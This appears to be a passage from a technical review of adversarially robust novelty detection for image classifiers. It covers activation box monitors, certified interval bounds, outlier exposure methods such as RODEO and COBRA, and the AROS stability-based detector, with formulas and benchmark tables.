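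Engineers can change a box monitor's tolerance and its number of boxes per class without changing the network. When Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar attacked only the classifier, the monitor caught more of the altered digits with two or three boxes per class than with one. It caught fewer with a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.25 than with no tolerance.

An image changed just enough to be misclassified probably produces internal values unlike those of most training images in the wrong class. Those values may therefore fall in the gaps between clusters, which smaller boxes leave out.

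The tolerance enlarges each box again in every dimension, and the added volume grows quickly with the number of neurons. If the monitor reads 40 neurons, making each side of a box 10% longer multiplies its volume by 1.1^40, or about 45, and making each side 25% longer multiplies it by about 7,500. Few ordinary images would fall in the added space, but an attacker can search for an image that does.

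Smaller boxes also reject more known images. If a class has 6,000 training records, the chance that a new image of that class falls outside their range on any one neuron is 2 in 6,001. Over 40 neurons, the chance that this happens at least once is at most 40 × 2/6,001, or 1.3%. If engineers split the records into three clusters of 2,000, and each new image fits only its own cluster's box, this upper limit rises to 4%. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar do not report how many clean digits each setting rejected.

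### Widening the boxes by a calculated amount

With a plain tolerance, engineers have to guess how much to widen the boxes. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) calculates the amount from the size of the change that the monitor should ignore. For each training image, the method works out a lower and an upper limit for each monitored neuron, covering every version of the image in which no pixel differs by more than Δ. The neuron's recorded range runs from the smallest lower limit to the largest upper limit across all training images.

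Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 from two pixels, and a training image has x₁ = 0.30 and x₂ = 0.40, so the neuron's value is 0.30. If each pixel may change by up to 0.02, the value is lowest at x₁ = 0.28 and x₂ = 0.42, which gives 0.24, and highest at x₁ = 0.32 and x₂ = 0.38, which gives 0.36. The range must therefore cover 0.24 to 0.36. A neuron that reacts less to the pixels gets a smaller margin, whereas a plain tolerance widens every range by the same percentage.

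Interval bound propagation uses the limits for one layer to calculate the limits for the next. It is fast but can overestimate the ranges, because it treats neurons as if they varied independently. If two neurons both copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but with Δ = 0.02 the calculation allows anything from −0.04 to 0.04. Over many layers, such errors can make the ranges much wider than necessary. Engineers can apply Δ to the values in a later layer, which leaves fewer layers to calculate through, but Δ then no longer directly limits the change in pixels.

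Cheng proves that if the monitor gives a warning, no training image lies within Δ of the input, so no false-novelty attack within Δ can succeed on a training image. Real attacks start from new images, which get less protection. If a new image differs from the nearest training image by at most 0.01, and Δ is 0.03, the guarantee covers attacks of up to 0.02. Photographs of different objects usually differ by far more than 0.03 at some pixel, and the guarantee then doesn't cover attacks of any size.

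Widening the monitor's ranges can make false-familiarity and joint attacks easier. Each widened range contains the original one, so the new monitor accepts everything the old one did, and more.

Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that planned a vehicle's path from camera images. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. This is good evidence that the wider ranges tolerate small natural variations, such as changes in daylight. The test does not measure resistance to attacks, since nobody searched for changes that would fool the monitor.

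### Guaranteed limits for novel images

The same interval calculation can protect against false familiarity when applied to novel images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* introduced GOOD, a detector that uses it this way. During training, GOOD calculates an upper limit on the probability that any known class could reach within the perturbation budget around a novel image, and adjusts the network to lower that limit. If the limit for a test image is below the acceptance threshold, no attack within the budget can get the image accepted.

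Like DISTRO, ProoD (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2022) gets its guarantee from a separate network that estimates how likely an image is to be familiar. A low upper limit on that estimate keeps the final probability low, however certain the attacker makes the main classifier. But for novel images that look very different from the training images, the limit can be close to 1, which guarantees nothing. Neither GOOD nor ProoD guarantees that known images will be accepted under attack.

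### Why training needs examples of novelty

Adversarial training repeatedly finds the change within the budget that most increases the network's error on each training image, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. Engineers have examples of every class when training a classifier, but they often have only known images when training a novelty detector, so the network never learns to recognise a disguised novel image.

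Training on known images alone can still help. *ARAE* (2021) trains an auto-encoder to keep its bottleneck code stable when an attacker alters the input. This is meant to teach it meaningful features of the known class instead of generic details that also let it copy novel images. The paper reports that this simple network matches or beats more complex detectors on six datasets.

Most recent methods add novel examples to the training data, a technique called outlier exposure. A model that Mirzaei and colleagues analyse in their paper on RODEO explains why the choice of examples matters. In a one-dimensional version, each image is a single number with a standard deviation of 1. Known images centre on 0, and the novel images that the detector will meet centre on 4. The novel training examples centre on m, so the best threshold from training is m/2. If an attacker can shift each number by 0.5,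 the error rates are

known images rejected = 1 − Φ(m/2 − 0.5)

novel images accepted = 1 − Φ(4 − m/2 − 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z:

| Centre of the novel training examples | Threshold | Known images rejected | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 5 | almost 0% | 93.3% |

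Training examples that are too far from the known images leave a wide gap, and the detector accepts real novel images that fall inside it. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the total error under small attacks rises as the training examples move further beyond the real novel images. Their theorem does not cover the first row, where the examples are too close and the detector rejects many known images.

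The examples also need to be diverse. If they all lie to the right of the known images, the detector learns nothing about novel images on the left and may accept all of them.

### Where the examples come from

RODEO generates its own novel examples in four steps:

1. It looks for words close in meaning to the known label, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw".
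2. It adds noise to a known image and lets a diffusion model remove it, while CLIP, a model that matches images with text, steers the result towards the new label.
3. It discards results that still match the known label too well.
4. It adversarially trains a classifier with one extra class for the generated images. The network's output for that class is the novelty score.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared its images with other sources of novel examples. They attacked known and novel images with 1,000 steps of PGD, at a budget of 8/255 for the first two datasets and 2/255 for the others. Each cell gives the AUROC on clean images and then under attack:

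| Novel training examples | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | MVTec-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.644 / 0.152 | 0.601 / 0.116 | 0.590 / 0.005 | 0.419 / 0.000 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.873 / 0.693 | 0.900 / 0.428 | 0.618 / 0.013 | 0.646 / 0.000 |
| RODEO's generated images | 0.874 / 0.702 | 0.994 / 0.946 | 0.873 / 0.686 | 0.615 / 0.149 |

For CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs worked almost as well as generated ones, probably because they already resemble the known images. Generation made a large difference for digits and CT scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. The generated images may also give RODEO an unfair advantage on CIFAR-10. If cars are the known class, the nearby words could include "truck", one of the novel classes in the test.

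RODEO was weak at finding manufacturing defects under attack. Its AUROC on MVTec-AD was 0.149, compared with 0.240 for PrincipaLS in the same tests and 0.811 for AdvRAD, as reported in AdvRAD's own paper at the same attack budget.

COBRA, introduced in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025), is designed for industrial uses and needs neither text labels nor pretrained models. It creates novel examples by distorting known images at least twice, for instance by shuffling pieces, erasing areas or blurring heavily. A separate model checks each result, and COBRA distorts it again if it still looks normal. The check is needed because some changes, such as rotating a piece of carpet, don't make an image abnormal.

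COBRA then adapts contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar internal values to two slightly altered versions of one image and different values to all other pairs. Ordinary contrastive learning also pushes two normal images apart, although the detector should group them together. COBRA adds a term that pushes each image away from its own distorted version:

L = −log [(e^(s(x₁, x₂)/τ) − e^(s(x₁, x′)/τ)) / Σ e^(s(x₁, xₖ)/τ)]

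Here s measures similarity, x₁ and x₂ are the slightly altered versions, x′ is the distorted one and τ is a temperature. The sum still includes other normal images, so COBRA reduces the relative weight of the unwanted push without removing it. Its reported improvement in detection under attack is 26.1%. *PatchGuard* (2025) also uses artificial anomalies, together with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. It aims to locate the anomaly as well as detect it.

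### AROS

AROS creates novel examples as features, the network's internal values, instead of as images. Mirzaei and Mathis first adversarially train a classifier on known images and remove its last layer, so that it outputs these features. They then fit a normal distribution to each class's features, draw random points from it and keep only the most improbable ones as fake novel examples.

The features then pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves them continuously according to a learned rule:

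dz/dt = h(z)

A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because the features stop moving there. If the equilibrium is stable, features that start nearby move back towards it. Suppose h(z) = −0.5 · (z − 1), which has an equilibrium at 1, and an attacker shifts the starting value to 1.10. After 5 units of time, the duration AROS uses, the displacement shrinks from 0.10 to 0.10 · e^(−2.5), or about 0.008. With +0.5 instead of −0.5, it would grow to about 1.22.

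To make both known and fake novel features settle at stable points, Mirzaei and Mathis train with the loss

L = C + γ₁ · ‖h(z)‖ + γ₂ · exp(Σ Jᵢᵢ) + γ₃ · exp(Σ(−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σ |Jᵢⱼ|))

C is the error in telling known features from fake novel ones. The second term is small when the features start near an equilibrium. J is the matrix of derivatives of h, and the last two terms push its diagonal entries below zero and make them larger in size than the other entries in their rows combined. A standard theorem then implies stability. (The paper prints a minus sign before the sum in the γ₂ term, which would reward instability and contradicts its own explanation.)

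A final layer converts the result into a probability of novelty. Its two sets of weights are at right angles to keep the equilibria for known and novel inputs far apart.

This design rests on Lyapunov's theory, which covers small displacements around an equilibrium. The theory does not establish how much the pixels can safely change, because a small change to the image can move the features far enough that they settle at the wrong point.

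#### Which parts of AROS matter

Mirzaei and Mathis replaced one part at a time. Here CIFAR-10 supplies the known classes and CIFAR-100 the novel ones, and the attack is PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255:

| Version | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| Random noise instead of fake novel features | 0.853 | 0.765 |
| Ordinary final layer | 0.856 | 0.673 |
| Classifier without adversarial training | 0.901 | 0.567 |
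| No stability terms in the loss | 0.814 | 0.176 |

The stability terms matter most, and the choice of novel examples matters much less than it does in RODEO. SODEF, an earlier stable classifier trained only on known images, still had an AUROC of 0.619 under attack when Mirzaei and Mathis scored images by its largest softmax probability.

This reliance on stability also calls for caution, because a layer that shrinks an attacker's displacement by a factor of 12, as in the numerical example, shrinks the gradient by the same factor. Stronger shrinking could make the gradient too small for PGD to follow, which Athalye and colleagues describe as one cause of obfuscated gradients.

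Several results suggest that this effect is limited. AutoAttack, which includes a search that needs no gradient, lowered the AUROC only to 0.789, and an adaptive version lowered it to 0.764. Doubling the PGD budget to 16/255 lowered the AUROC to 0.703, while three attacks prepared on other models lowered it only to between 0.823 and 0.847 at that budget. Bypassing the differential equation when computing the gradient, as BPDA does with rounding, would be a stronger check.

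At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, AROS also accepted 39.3% of clean novel images from CIFAR-100 and 45.2% of attacked ones. RODEO accepted 42.9% and 81.3%, respectively. Attacks therefore gain little against AROS, but it accepts about two in five novel images even without an attack.

Training takes about 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet on one graphics card.

### Results of robust training

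The choice of novel test images can change a detector's apparent robustness more than the choice of attack. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, RODEO's developers measured an average AUROC of 0.695 under attack across several collections of novel images. Mirzaei and Mathis measured 0.378 with CIFAR-100 as the only novel collection, and point out that the developers' average included easy cases such as handwritten digits.

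Some of their comparison figures for ALOE and ATD look unreliable. ALOE adversarially trains on real novel images, while ATD generates its novel examples. For two sets of scenes, each method's results are identical whether the known classes come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. This suggests a copying error, so the table below leaves those figures out.

In every test below, the attacker altered both known and novel images. PGD ran for 1,000 steps. The results come from Mirzaei and Mathis, except for tests where only one digit or product was known, which come from RODEO's developers.

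| Detector | Known classes | Novel images | Budget | Attack | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier adversarially trained on known images only | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | PGD | 0.793 | 0.160 |
| ALOE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.788 | 0.148 |
| ATD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.820 | 0.362 |
| RODEO | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.756 | 0.359 |
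| AROS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.882 | 0.789 |
| RODEO | CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 8/255 | PGD | 0.990 | 0.851 |
| AROS | CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 8/255 | PGD | 0.906 | 0.824 |
| RODEO | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| AROS | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| RODEO | ImageNet | Scenes (Places) | 4/255 | PGD | 0.692 | 0.185 |
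| AROS | ImageNet | Scenes (Places) | 4/255 | PGD | 0.762 | 0.681 |
| RODEO | One MNIST digit | The other nine digits | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 0.994 | 0.952 |
| RODEO | One MVTec-AD product | Defects in that product | 2/255 | AutoAttack | 0.615 | 0.142 |
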